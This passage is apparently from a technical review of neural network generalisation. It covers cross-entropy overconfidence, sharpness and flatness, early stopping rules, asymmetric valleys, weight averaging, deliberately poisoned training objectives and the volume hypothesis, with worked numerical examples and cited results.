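Examples that the network only just gets right can't account for large increases in held-out loss, though they are a common explanation for the rise. With ten classes, the right class must have a probability of at least 0.1 to be the largest, so the loss on a correctly classified example is never more than log 10, about 2.3. For four of the networks, each with three hidden layers of 100 units, Venter and colleagues plotted the distribution of losses throughout training. The loss fell for the great majority of held-out images and rose to extreme values for a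 small minority. The images with the highest losses at the end had been outliers for most of training, and most images were never outliers.

The largest weights grew at around the same time as the outliers' losses. Venter and colleagues conclude that training enlarged particular weights to fit unusual training examples. The timing is consistent with this, but they did not limit the weights' growth to see whether the outliers disappeared, and they did not train any networks with squared error.

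*Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes* (2021) found the same effect along a straight line through the loss landscape. Towards the trained end of the line, the test loss of fully connected MNIST networks rose while the training loss stayed small and accuracy did not change. The paper attributes the rise to overconfidence. For larger image classifiers, *Uncertainty Weighted Gradients for Model Calibration* (2025) reports that by the last of 350 passes, networks trained with cross-entropy often gave wrong answers with nearly 100% confidence.

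### Flatter solutions with higher held-out error

Under cross-entropy, the training error can become less sharp as this kind of overfitting gets worse. In the example with 20 points, the curvature of the training error with respect to s is o(1 − o), which is 0.197 at s = 1, 0.0066 at s = 5 and 0.000045 at s = 10. The solution with the highest held-out cross-entropy is by far the flattest.

Granziol (2020), in *Flatness is a False Friend*, argues that the Hessian of a neural network's loss should go to zero along with the training error. When the error is small, cross-entropy is close to a sum of terms of the form e^(−margin). The second derivatives of each term are a polynomial in the weights multiplied by the same exponential, and as the weights grow, the exponential shrinks faster than any polynomial grows.

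Granziol's toy model multiplies three weights together, and its error on one example is e^(−abc). If all three weights equal a, the largest curvature is 0.37 at a = 1, 0.68 at a = 1.2, 0.015 at a = 2 and 0.00002 at a = 2.5, so sharpness rises before it falls almost to zero. (These figures include a term for each pair of weights that the Hessian printed in the paper omits.) Larger networks behave similarly. In *Mirror Descent at the Edge of Stability* (2026), the sharpness of a small network trained with cross-entropy on part of CIFAR-10 hovered slightly above 2/η, the stability limit for learning rate η, and then returned to zero.

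The theory predicts that weight decay, which keeps the weights small, makes solutions sharper even though it usually improves generalisation. Granziol's experiments support this prediction. Each cell gives the figure without weight decay, then with it. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the Hessian's squared entries.

| Network and data | Validation accuracy, % | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|
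| Logistic regression, MNIST | 93.48 / 94.08 | 12.26 / 15.84 (largest eigenvalue) |
| 100 hidden units, MNIST | 94.4 / 96.7 | 0.12 / 0.16 (Frobenius norm) |
| 164-layer residual network, CIFAR-100 | 73.12 / 77.36 | 0.00005 / 0.003 (Frobenius norm) |

The first difference in accuracy is small, about 30 of 5,000 validation images, but the other two are not. With weight decay, a nine-layer convolutional network had a smaller gap between training and test loss, 1.57 against 1.89 without it, and was also sharper.

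These comparisons involve solutions with different training errors. Without weight decay, a network's weights grow further towards infinity, so its low sharpness partly reflects how closely it has fitted the data. The results show that sharpness at the end of training is a poor guide to generalisation when confidence differs. They do not test whether the flatter of two solutions with the same cross-entropy and similar weights generalises better.

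Correcting for the size of the weights does not fully solve the problem. Relative flatness, one such correction, multiplies a curvature term by the squared length of the last layer's weights. In the 20-point example it is proportional to s²o(1 − o), which is 0.197 at s = 1, 0.166 at s = 5 and 0.0045 at s = 10. *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026) warns that this measure can change substantially with confidence even if the classifier stays the same. *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (2025) shows that arbitrarily flat solutions can fit the training data exactly, so flatness alone does not guarantee generalisation. Flatness combined with low confidence does guarantee it for networks with a single input, and the guarantee is stronger where the predictions are less certain.

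### The high-gradient points of 2019

The gradient vanishes along with the curvature as confidence grows, so it may seem odd that any low-error points had a large gradient. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) points to the missing factor. Curvature depends on how the loss bends as the outputs change, which confidence reduces, and on how sensitive the outputs are to the weights, which can stay high. A simple bound shows the same for the gradient. For any example, the cross-entropy slope 1 − o is never larger than the loss −log o, and therefore

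gradient magnitude ≤ training error × greatest sensitivity

where sensitivity is the length of the vector of slopes of x with respect to the weights. A point with a training error of 0.02 and a gradient of 2 must have a sensitivity of at least 100.

In a network like the Iris classifier, the output weights contribute little to the gradient of x. The slopes of x with respect to these weights are the hidden units' outputs, which are at most 1, so four hidden units and a bias contribute a norm of at most √5, or about 2.2. Anything beyond that comes from the hidden layer, where a weight's effect on x is proportional to the output weight it feeds into. With inputs of ordinary size, a large gradient at a very low cross-entropy is therefore a sign of large output weights. These tend to produce extreme outputs on held-out examples, right or wrong, and the cross-entropy loss on the wrong ones has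 no upper limit.

This would explain why the low-error, high-gradient points on the Cancer problem had high held-out error under cross-entropy but low held-out error under squared error, although the accuracies were almost the same. It also fits with the two branches appearing when the walks started from weights between −10 and 10. A similar bound holds for squared error, with an extra factor of 2, but each wrong output adds at most 1 to the error. Bosman and colleagues do not report the size of the weights or the outputs, so this explanation is a conjecture, which could be tested on their data.

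### Squared error in recent classifiers

The survey *Regularisation in neural networks* (2026) still lists squared error as more resilient to overfitting than cross-entropy. Much recent work on squared error, however, applies it to the raw outputs x instead of to sigmoid or softmax probabilities. The minimum is then usually at finite weights, because an output of 5 has a higher loss than an output of 1 when the target is 1, but the loss on a wrong answer is no longer bounded.

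*Flatland* (2026) gives a lower bound on the sharpness of one block of the Hessian, which is 2/K under squared error, where K is the number of classes, and zero under cross-entropy. The cross-entropy points with sharpness well below 1/K were also the ones with very small training loss and gradient. Squared error gave higher test accuracy with one image classifier (VGG-11), and cross-entropy did with two others (ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121). Like a 2021 comparison by Hui and Belkin, *Flatland* concludes that there is very little numerical evidence for preferring cross-entropy.

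*On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025) suggests that the advantage of cross-entropy over squared error depends on how initial weights and learning rates are scaled. Under the standard scaling, wide networks remain stable at much larger learning rates with cross-entropy, which improves generalisation. The paper predicted that cross-entropy would no longer be clearly better under μP, an alternative scaling that keeps training stable as networks get wider, and its experiments confirmed this.

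Squared error on probabilities, also known as the Brier loss, is closer to the 2019 setting. *Forecasting NCAA Basketball Outcomes with Deep Learning* (2025) trained two types of network to predict the winners of college basketball games:

| Network | Training loss | Accuracy, % | Squared error of the probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Cross-entropy | 73.3 | 0.1617 |
| LSTM | Brier | 72.8 | 0.1589 |
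| Transformer | Cross-entropy | 73.6 | 0.1638 |
| Transformer | Brier | 73.0 | 0.1609 |

Networks trained with cross-entropy were slightly more accurate, and those trained with the Brier loss gave slightly better probabilities. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) compared losses on small training sets, including 5,000 images from CIFAR-10. Networks trained with either loss were overconfident when their confidence was high, as one would expect if neither loss has a finite minimum once a network fits its training set.

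## Stopping short of the training minimum

Stopping training before the weights get close to the minimum also stops the growth in confidence that raises held-out cross-entropy. On Heart, the 2019 walks had their lowest held-out errors at the edge of the flat region around the minimum. There is also older evidence from the same data. Bosman and colleagues took Diabetes, Glass, Cancer and Heart from Proben1, a 1994 collection of benchmark problems. *Early Stopping* (Prechelt, 1998) used twelve Proben1 problems, including these four, to compare rules for deciding when to stop.

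### Fourteen stopping rules

Prechelt trained each network on half of the examples. A quarter formed the validation set, which decided when to stop, and the last quarter formed the test set, which measured the result. Let E_va(t) be the validation error after epoch t (an epoch is one pass through the training examples) and E_opt(t) the lowest validation error up to then. The "generalisation loss" is the percentage by which the current error exceeds the lowest:

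GL(t) = 100 × (E_va(t) / E_opt(t) − 1)

The rules come in three families:

- GL_α stops as soon as GL(t) is greater than α.
- PQ_α stops as soon as GL(t)/P(t) is greater than α. Here P(t) = 1000 × (average training error over the last five epochs / lowest training error in those epochs − 1), so a network whose training error is still falling fast gets more leeway.
- UP_s stops when the validation error has risen over s successive blocks of five epochs, however small the rises.

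Suppose the lowest validation error so far is 0.200 and the current one is 0.206, so GL is 3. GL₂ stops training and GL₅ continues. If the training error averaged 0.102 over the last five epochs, with a minimum of 0.100, P is 20 and the quotient GL/P is 0.15, too low for any of the PQ rules to stop training. Every rule returns the weights from the epoch with the lowest validation error, not those from the epoch when training stopped.

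Prechelt trained 12 network shapes, each with one or two hidden layers, three times on each of three random splits of every problem. This gave 1,296 training runs, all with squared error, and Prechelt applied all fourteen rules to each. The table shows seven of the rules, with training time and test error relative to GL₂. The last column gives the share of runs in which the rule reached the lowest validation error of all fourteen.

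| Rule | Training time | Test error | Found the lowest validation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| UP₂ | 0.77 | 1.024 | 59% |
| GL₁ | 0.82 | 1.010 | 68% |
| GL₂ | 1.00 | 1.000 | 72% |
| UP₄ | 1.57 | 0.997 | 67% |
| GL₅ | 2.01 | 0.991 | 77% |
| PQ₃ | 3.10 | 0.988 | 80% |
| UP₈ | 3.26 | 0.988 | 76% |

Test error is 3.5% lower with the slowest stopping rules than with the fastest (Prechelt rounds this to 4%), but training takes about four times as long. This gain comes from stopping later. The comparison leaves out the weights at the end of full training, so it does not measure how much early stopping improves on not stopping at all. It does show that the first rise in validation error is not a reliable sign that the lowest value has passed.

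### Why held-out curves have several dips

One of Prechelt's Glass networks, with two hidden layers of four units, had 16 local minima in its validation error before severe overfitting began at about epoch 400. The first deep one came at epoch 45 and the lowest at epoch 205. Training to epoch 400 instead of stopping soon after epoch 45 took about seven times as long and improved the validation error by 1.1%. With only about 53 shards in the validation set, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

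Prechelt gives several reasons for the jagged shape. Training takes steps of finite size, which sometimes change the network abruptly. The same change in a weight matters more in some parts of weight space than in others. The validation set is also small, so its error only approximates the error on the whole population.

Held-out error can dip twice even in a smooth parabolic valley, because training settles quickly in steep directions and slowly in gentle ones. Suppose a valley over two weights has curvatures of 100 and 1, and training starts 0.2 from the minimum in the steep direction and 2 from it in the gentle direction. The held-out minimum lies on the same side as the starting point, 0.05 and 0.5 from the training minimum in those directions. With a learning rate of 0.001, the training error falls at every step, from 4 towards 0. The held-out error starts at 2.25, falls to 1.08 at step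 14, climbs to 1.13 by step 33, falls to 0.125 around step 1,386 and ends at 0.25. The two dips occur because the steep weight passes its best held-out value after about 14 steps and the gentle weight after about 1,386. If each step is an epoch, GL₃ stops during the first climb and returns weights with more than eight times the lowest held-out error, while GL₅ continues through the climb and reaches the second dip.

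In this example, stopping early helps because the held-out minimum lies between the start and the training minimum. If it lay beyond the training minimum in both directions, the held-out error would fall throughout training. Stopping early can still help on average, because it shortens runs that would overshoot by more than it shortens runs that would undershoot. Suppose a weight starts at 0, its best value for the population is 0.2, and the training minimum is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.1. Training to the minimum gives an average squared distance of 0.01 from the best value. Stopping 80% of the way there gives a weight of 0.24 or 0.08 and an average squared distance of 0.008, which is 20% lower.

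With 100 times as many examples, the training minimum would be off by 0.01 instead of 0.1. Stopping at the best point, 99.75% of the way to it, would then lower the average squared distance by only 0.25%. This agrees with a theoretical result by Amari and colleagues, which Prechelt cites, that early stopping is not useful when there are very many examples.

### Small networks in 2026

Stopping too soon is a serious risk when training small classifiers. In *Don't stop me now*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained networks with one hidden layer on 26 datasets from the UCI repository for up to 20,000 epochs. The networks had between 0.3 and 50 weights per training example. For each run, they compared the best epoch on the validation set over the full run with the epoch where training would have ended if it stopped after 20 epochs without improvement on that set (a patience of 20).

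The table covers the networks trained with cross-entropy. It shows how far test accuracy fell below the run's highest, as a percentage of that highest value. The figures are 95th percentiles, so one run in twenty did worse.

| Quantity tracked on the validation set | Patience of 20 | Full run, best epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 17.1% | 12.5% |
| Accuracy | 19.8% | 10.4% |

Accuracy was the better guide when the whole run was available but the worse one when it also decided when to stop, because it moves in jumps and can easily stay level for 20 epochs while the network is still learning. The difference was larger when the rule tracked macro-F1, which counts every class equally: 43.4% with patience and 17.1% with the full run. The shortfalls are somewhat exaggerated, since the highest of up to 20,000 test accuracies is partly luck. The study also left out datasets with fewer than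 1,000 examples, so it did not cover Iris, Glass, Diabetes, Cancer or Heart.

Picking the best epoch afterwards still avoids the final weights. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) examined whether the final weights are worse at all, using data that should make overfitting likely. They trained on 5,600 correctly labelled photographs of cats and dogs and 1,400 photographs of cars randomly labelled "cat" or "dog". They used squared error, no weight decay, and networks with about 1, 10 or 100 weights per photograph.

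In the smaller or shallower networks, the error on new images of cats and dogs fell and then rose as the networks learned the random labels. The larger, deeper convolutional networks did best after they had learned every random label, and hardly got worse afterwards. The same was true with cross-entropy and altered copies of the images. The Iris network, with its four hidden units, is much more like the networks that got worse.

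Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also solved a simpler case exactly. A kernel model predicts the label of a new input by adding up contributions from the training examples, weighted by similarity. In their setting, the similarity has a linear part of strength μ₁, which learns the rule that the examples share, and a remainder of strength μ⋆, which can fit single labels while barely affecting predictions on new inputs. If a fraction ε of the labels is random, stopping early helps only when

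μ₁/μ⋆ > 1 / √(π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1)

With 20% random labels, the threshold ratio is 0.83. A model above it has to distort its rule to fit the random labels, while a model below it has enough spare capacity to fit them without doing so. For a model with a ratio of 0.73, stopping early helps only if more than 26% of the labels are random, and the gain is then a few tenths of a percentage point. The number of training examples changes the size of the gain but not the threshold. The authors do not claim that large neural networks acquire the same balance during training, and they leave open why those networks behave as they do.

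### Valleys with one steep side

The better points so far have been on the path to the minimum, but in a lopsided valley a point beside the minimum can be better even if training has already passed through the minimum. He and colleagues call a direction asymmetric if, over some range of distances from the minimum, the training error rises with a slope below p on one side and above c·p on the other, where c is greater than 1.

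Their theorem has two main assumptions. The first is the random shift assumption, with the shift equally likely to go either way and a mismatch of up to ξ allowed after it. The second is that the valley stays asymmetric in the surrounding region. Moving a distance l towards the gentle side then lowers the expected population error, for each asymmetric direction, by at least

(c − 1) · l · p / 2 − 2ξ

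as long as l is large enough to make this positive and no longer than the shift.

For example, suppose the training error forms a V-shaped valley, rising with slope 1 to the right of the minimum and slope 10 to the left. Suppose the held-out error forms the same V, shifted by 0.1 to the right or left with equal probability.

| Position | E_t | E_g, shift right | E_g, shift left | Average E_g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
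| −0.05 (steep side) | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.05 | 0.775 |
| 0 (minimum) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.550 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.325 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.100 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.200 |

Between 0 and 0.10, points with higher training error have lower average held-out error. Each extra 0.01 of training error lowers the average held-out error by 0.045, which matches the formula for c = 10, p = 1 and ξ = 0. On the steep side and beyond 0.10, the two errors rise together. The reversal between 0 and 0.10 holds only on average. If the shift goes left, the minimum has a lower held-out error than any point to its right.

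(The paper gives the upper limit on l as the larger of two distances, but it has to be the smaller. Otherwise the theorem would cover a move of 0.20 in this valley and promise a reduction of 0.9, when the error at the minimum is only 0.55.)

In the examples He and colleagues give from their deep image classifiers, c ranges from 2.3 to 452. They found these directions by drawing random ones whose entries were all between 0 and 1. Directions with entries between −1 and 1 were usually not asymmetric. *Exploring and Exploiting the Asymmetric Valley of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) offers the explanation that the loss tends to be flatter in directions whose signs agree with those of the trained weights.

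The measurements do not establish that the theorem applies to ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10. The theorem requires the shift to lie within the range of distances where the valley is asymmetric. Asymmetry in the examples starts at a distance of 1.2 or 2, but the measured shift was 0.4. The theorem could still apply if the valley is also asymmetric closer in, with a smaller c, but these figures do not show that.

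Lopsided valleys may also be less common in small networks. He and colleagues trace much of the asymmetry to batch normalisation, a layer that rescales the signals inside a network. The sigmoid networks of 2019 did not have this layer. In ResNet-110, directions that moved only the batch-normalisation weights were flat on one side and steep on the other, while directions that moved only the other weights were steep on both sides. The NeurIPS version of their paper adds experiments on simple two-layer networks.

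### Averaging weights along the path

Nobody knows in advance which side of a valley is gentle, but gradient descent can find it by spending more steps there. In the V-shaped valley with a learning rate of 0.01, a step moves the weight by 0.1 from the steep side and by 0.01 from the gentle side. From −0.005, the weight jumps to 0.095 and then needs ten steps to come back. The average position over this eleven-step cycle is 0.045, on the gentle side, where the average held-out error is 0.35 instead of 0.55. The 2019 walks would not have shown this effect, because their step sizes did not depend on the slope.

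Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018), in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, used averaging as a training method. They trained image classifiers normally for about three quarters of the usual epochs, then switched to a constant learning rate and averaged the weights from the end of each remaining epoch. The table gives test accuracy in per cent after the same total number of epochs, averaged over three runs.

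| Network and data | Ordinary training | Averaged weights |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 72.55 | 73.91 |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 78.49 | 79.77 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 80.82 | 81.46 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.25 | 93.59 |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-10 | 95.28 | 95.56 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 96.18 | 96.45 |

For ResNet-164 on CIFAR-100, ordinary training ended with slightly lower training loss than weight averaging, but also lower test accuracy. The training loss had no barrier on the straight line between the two solutions. It rose steeply just beyond the ordinary solution and stayed low towards the averaged one, so both lay in one lopsided valley. Izmailov and colleagues measured loss on the training set but error rate on the test set. A study by He and colleagues measured loss on both sets for the same kind of network and found the same reversal, with higher training loss and lower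 test loss at the averaged weights.

Averaging weights does not raise the training error above that of the points averaged. Izmailov and colleagues also trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-100 with a constant learning rate. Its individual weight settings reached about 65% accuracy, and the average of those from epochs 140 to 300 reached 81.7%. Large steps kept each setting away from the centre of the valley, but in different directions, so most of these displacements cancelled out in the average.

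The gain can also come from approximating the average of several networks' outputs, a standard way to improve accuracy that does not depend on steep and gentle sides. When the averaged networks are close together, their outputs change almost linearly with the weights, so a network with the average weights gives nearly the average of their outputs. In a test on ResNet-164, the single averaged network and the combined predictions of the separate networks agreed on 95.26% of images.

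A larger test, *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (Ajroldi, Orvieto and Geiping, 2025), found less to gain at the end of training. It added averaging to a heavily tuned optimiser on seven tasks, including translation, speech recognition and image classification. On average, the averaged weights reached a target validation score in 78% of the steps needed without averaging, but their lead shrank as training went on, and the best score mostly improved only slightly. Throughout training, they performed about as well as a run whose learning rate had fallen sooner. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from removing the noise of large steps, which a falling learning rate also does. Averaging could not fully replace a falling learning rate schedule in these experiments, and where the schedule is already good, training to the end loses little validation performance.

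## How common bad low-error solutions are: poisoned training and random sampling

Early stopping and weight averaging select points on or near the path of ordinary training. Other points in the landscape fit the training data equally well but do little better than guessing on new data. Ordinary training almost never ends at these points, so researchers had to seek them out.

### Training a network to fail

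Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, did this by "poisoning" the objective. Besides the training set, they used a poison set of other examples from the same source, and they trained the network to get those wrong. If p is the probability that the network gives to an example's true class, the objective is

(1 − β) × average of −log p over the training set + β × average of −log(1 − p) over the poison set

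The first part is the usual cross-entropy. The second approaches zero as the probability the network assigns to each poison example's true class falls to zero. The poison factor β is the share of poison examples in each batch. If the network has enough weights, training can bring both parts close to zero. The network then fits the training set but misclassifies most new examples.

Their first task was the swiss roll, in which points of two classes wind around each other in a plane. A fully connected network trained in the ordinary way classified every training point and 98.5% of the test points correctly. Huang and colleagues then resumed training with the poisoned objective from the weights at every tenth epoch of that run. Each time, they found a nearby solution with almost perfect training accuracy but a test accuracy below 53%, where guessing gives 50%.

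The second task was SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs with 531,000 extra images that could serve as poison. An 18-layer residual network (ResNet-18) reached 97.1% test accuracy with ordinary training and 28.2% with poisoned training. Both versions started from the same weights, used the same settings apart from β, and classified all the training images correctly.

When plotted on the swiss roll, the ordinary network's boundary between the classes runs far from the training points. In the poisoned network, the training points sit on small islands of their own class or at the tips of thin peninsulas, so a slight change in the weights moves the boundary across many of these points.

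Training examples of opposite classes that lie close together make a minimum sharper, as a classifier with one measurement u shows. Its output is 1/(1 + e^(−w(u − b))), where b is the position of the boundary and w sets how abruptly the output changes there. Suppose two training examples of opposite classes are a distance d apart, with the boundary halfway between them, and the classifier gives each a probability of 0.99 for its true class. The average training error is then 0.01 for any d, but w has to be 9.2/d. The curvature with respect to b is w² × 0.99 × 0.01, which is 0.21 when the examples are 2 apart and 84 when they are 0.1 apart. A wrong label beside a correct one creates such a close pair. Fitting wrong labels therefore makes a solution sharper at the same training error, although fitting a larger set of correct labels can do so too.

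Merkulov and Oseledets (2019), in *Empirical Study of Extreme Overfitting Points of Neural Networks*, gave every test image a wrong label, copied these images until they were about as numerous as the training images, and trained on both sets together. They did this 200 times for each combination of three architectures and three image datasets. The networks ended with nearly 100% accuracy on the real training set and almost 0% on the test set, even with a penalty on large weights. The test result is less informative about generalisation because the networks had memorised wrong answers for the test images themselves. Huang and colleagues kept their poison images separate from the test images, so their 28.2% measures performance on images the network had never seen.

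Merkulov and Oseledets also restarted training from these points on the correct data. Gradient descent on small random batches (SGD) usually left them and reached solutions that generalised well, while gradient descent on the whole training set stayed at poor ones. They infer, without having computed any curvatures, that the bad points lie in very narrow pits, which SGD can escape because small batches add noise. They also report that the bad points lie farther from the starting weights than ordinary solutions do. Part of the extra distance could come from longer training if they compared runs after equal numbers of epochs, as they say at one point, because an epoch on the doubled dataset has about twice as many steps.

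### From width to volume

Huang and colleagues explain why ordinary training avoids bad solutions by the volume of the surrounding basins. They define a basin as the region around a solution in which the training loss stays below 0.1. From each solution they moved outwards in 3,000 random directions and recorded the distance r at which the loss crossed that threshold. For n weights, the volume is then

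V = ωₙ × average of rⁿ

where ωₙ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. On the house numbers, the basins of good solutions came out at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger than those of bad ones.

The exponent n accounts for most of that figure. If one basin is wider than another by the same factor in every direction, the ratio of their volumes is that factor to the power n:

| Weights | 9% wider | Twice as wide |
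|---|---|---|
| 35 (Iris) | 20 | 3 × 10¹⁰ |
| 341 (Heart) | 6 × 10¹² | 4 × 10¹⁰² |
| 269,722 (a ResNet-18 from the same paper) | 10^10,095 | 10^81,194 |

A basin 9% wider in every direction has a volume 10,000 orders of magnitude larger in a network with 269,722 weights, but only 20 times larger in the Iris network.

The measured volumes are unreliable. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) shows that this method very probably gives a result millions of orders of magnitude too small in large networks. For example, an ellipsoidal basin over 1,000 weights, with a radius of 10 in half of the directions and 1 in the other half, has the same volume as a ball of radius 3.2, the geometric mean. But in a random direction the edge is only about 1.4 away, because the short axes mostly determine this distance. Using 1.4 instead of 3.2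 makes the volume about 350 orders of magnitude too small. The formula is right on average only because of extremely rare directions that 3,000 samples will miss.

Scherlis and Belrose improve the estimate by sampling more often in directions where the loss is flat. They trained an image classifier with 3.4 million weights on CIFAR-10, with and without poison, and estimated the size of the region in which the network's outputs stay nearly the same. With either method of estimation, the poisoned network had the smaller region late in training. For much of the run its region had been the larger one, until around step 30,000, when its error on held-out images also began to diverge. They caution that it is still unclear how close their improved estimates come to the true volumes.

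Volume also depends on how the weights are scaled, and Huang and colleagues leave open how to define it so that rescaling does not change it.

### The volume hypothesis

According to the volume hypothesis, training finds good solutions because they take up far more of the low-error region than bad ones. In the strongest form of the hypothesis, training picks weight settings in proportion to volume, after allowing for their loss. Scherlis and Belrose think this is probably false for real networks, partly because gradient descent concentrates quickly along steep directions and slowly along gentle ones. They favour a weaker form, in which the chance of ending up in a basin is proportional to its volume, whatever happens inside it.

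Huang and colleagues support the hypothesis with evidence that the choice of optimiser matters little. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 13 methods, two of which do not use gradients. All 13 resulting classifiers generalised far better than a linear model with 298,369 weights that took pixels and products of pixels as inputs. The linear model classified every training image correctly but only 49% of the test images, compared with 92% for a ResNet-18 of similar size.

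If the volume of a basin determines which solution training finds, training should fail when the best solution is sharp. Huang and colleagues tested this on rings of red and blue dots. With a wide gap between the inner rings, their networks drew a circular boundary. When they narrowed the gap, a circle was still the simple answer, but it had to pass very close to the dots on both sides, making it a sharp solution. The networks instead drew boundaries around individual red dots and kept away from the more numerous blue ones. A preference for wide basins therefore helps only on problems where the correct solution lies in a wide basin.

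### Guess and check

None of these experiments measures how common bad solutions are among all the weight settings that fit the data. The most direct way to find out is to draw weights at random and keep those that classify every training example correctly. *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) calls this procedure "guess and check". It finds simple or flat solutions only as often as they occur among the randomly drawn weights that fit the data.

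Random sampling works only for tiny training sets, because a rule that answered at random would fit 16 examples of two classes about once in 65,536 tries and 32 examples about once in 4.3 billion. According to the slides of their talk *Loss landscape is all you need*, Chiang and colleagues used pairs of classes from MNIST or CIFAR-10, with 2 to 32 training images and 10,000 test images. Their network was LeNet, a small image network with over 10,000 weights, which could fit the training images while getting all 10,000 test images wrong. Even so, the randomly drawn networks did about as well on test images as networks trained with SGD.

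This result depends on how the networks are compared. Chiang and colleagues rescaled each layer's weights, computed the training loss, and compared only networks with losses in the same range. According to the slides, SGD does much better without that restriction, because most of the randomly drawn networks have a higher loss.

*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) found another problem in the starting weights. For each method, the study collected 2,000 LeNets that all classified the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7 correctly. With weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, as in the 2023 experiments, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess and check. With the standard initialisation, which scales the random weights to suit the size of each layer, SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3%. Guess and check's accuracy stayed the same, since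 multiplying a layer of these ReLU networks by a positive constant doesn't change the predicted class.

Weights between −1 and 1 are large for a network of this size and produce large outputs. The cross-entropy gradient is therefore almost zero once all 16 images are classified correctly, and training nearly stops while the boundary is still close to the images. With smaller starting weights, training continues and the boundary moves away from the images. Peleg and Hein also continued SGD from networks found by guess and check, again with the standard scale of weights, and nearly all of them improved.

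The typical fitted network on this task is therefore mediocre, with about 83% held-out accuracy. Volume can explain why training avoids the very poor solutions that poisoning produces, but not why SGD found a less common solution with 96% accuracy.

*Neural Redshift* (2024) argues that randomly drawn networks perform decently because of their architecture, which tends to produce simple functions when the weights are random. The 2023 results also held with squared error instead of cross-entropy, but not with a network designed to have no preference for simple functions.

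### More training examples

Other methods of estimating volumes gave a more favourable picture of the typical solution. In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used simulation techniques from physics to estimate how much of weight space has each combination of training loss and test performance. The most common low-loss states generally did better on test data than those SGD reached. In the 2026 journal version, this advantage is larger for narrower networks.

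The two sets of experiments used very different amounts of data, which matters because a weight setting with true accuracy q fits n independent training examples with probability qⁿ. Suppose that settings with 80% accuracy take up a billion times as much space as settings with 95% accuracy. A 95% setting is (0.95/0.8)¹⁶, or about 16, times as likely as an 80% setting to fit 16 examples, so nearly every fitted network is still an 80% network. With 120 examples the factor is about 900 million, and the two kinds are about equally common among fitted networks. With 600 it exceeds 10⁴⁴, and almost none of the fitted networks are 80% networks.

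In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) looked for this effect with training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, divided equally among ten classes. They restricted every weight to +1 or −1, which makes the number of possible settings finite, but even their smallest network, with 75,958 weights, had 2^75,958 settings.

They estimated how many settings have each pair of training accuracy A and test accuracy Q with the Wang–Landau algorithm. This is a random walk that flips a few weights at a time and keeps an estimate, g(A, Q), for each pair:

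1. Start with g = 1 for every pair.
2. Propose flipping a few weights and compute the new A and Q.
3. Accept the flip with probability g(old pair)/g(new pair), or always if this ratio is above 1.
4. Multiply g for the current pair by a factor greater than 1, so that the walk is less likely to return.

When the walk has visited all the pairs about equally often, the algorithm reduces the factor and repeats the process until the factor is almost 1. By then, g is proportional to the number of settings with each pair. The longest run took 645 hours.

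Among settings with perfect training accuracy, the estimated number at each test accuracy fell steeply on both sides of a peak, so a setting drawn at random would almost certainly have a test accuracy near the peak. For the smallest network, the table compares the test accuracy at the peak with that of trained networks, in per cent.

| Data | Training images | Random draw | Gradient descent, whole set | SGD |
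|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 55.9 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 78.3 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 81.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 69.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 75.7 |

As the training set grew, the lead of whole-set gradient descent over a random draw fell from 30 to 13.5 percentage points on MNIST and from 27 to 9 on Fashion-MNIST. The peak also became narrower, as the qⁿ calculation suggests. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the earlier studies disagreed because they used different amounts of data. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 images, where training matters most, while Yang and colleagues used much larger sets.

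This is plausible, but the experiment stops before random draws catch up. With 600 images, training still led by 5 to 14 points for all three networks on both datasets. The gap narrowed mostly between 30 and 300 images, and in some cases it grew again between 300 and 600. For a deeper network on MNIST, the lead of whole-set gradient descent grew from 8.3 to 12.6 points. Networks with weights of ±1 are also hard to train, and their SGD accuracies varied by as much as 10 points between runs.

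Pakman and colleagues doubt that volume is a basic explanation. Whether a solution generalises depends on the data it is later tested on, so the network and training set alone can't determine whether good solutions take up more space. They regard the larger volume of good solutions as a consequence of the bias towards simple functions, which helps when the true rule is simple.

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved in October a result of this kind for ReLU networks with continuous weights. Suppose that a small network of width w and depth d explains the data, and draw a larger network of width W and depth D at random from those that fit all n examples. Apart from constants and logarithms, the chance that it gives a wrong prediction on a new input is at most

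w d W D / n

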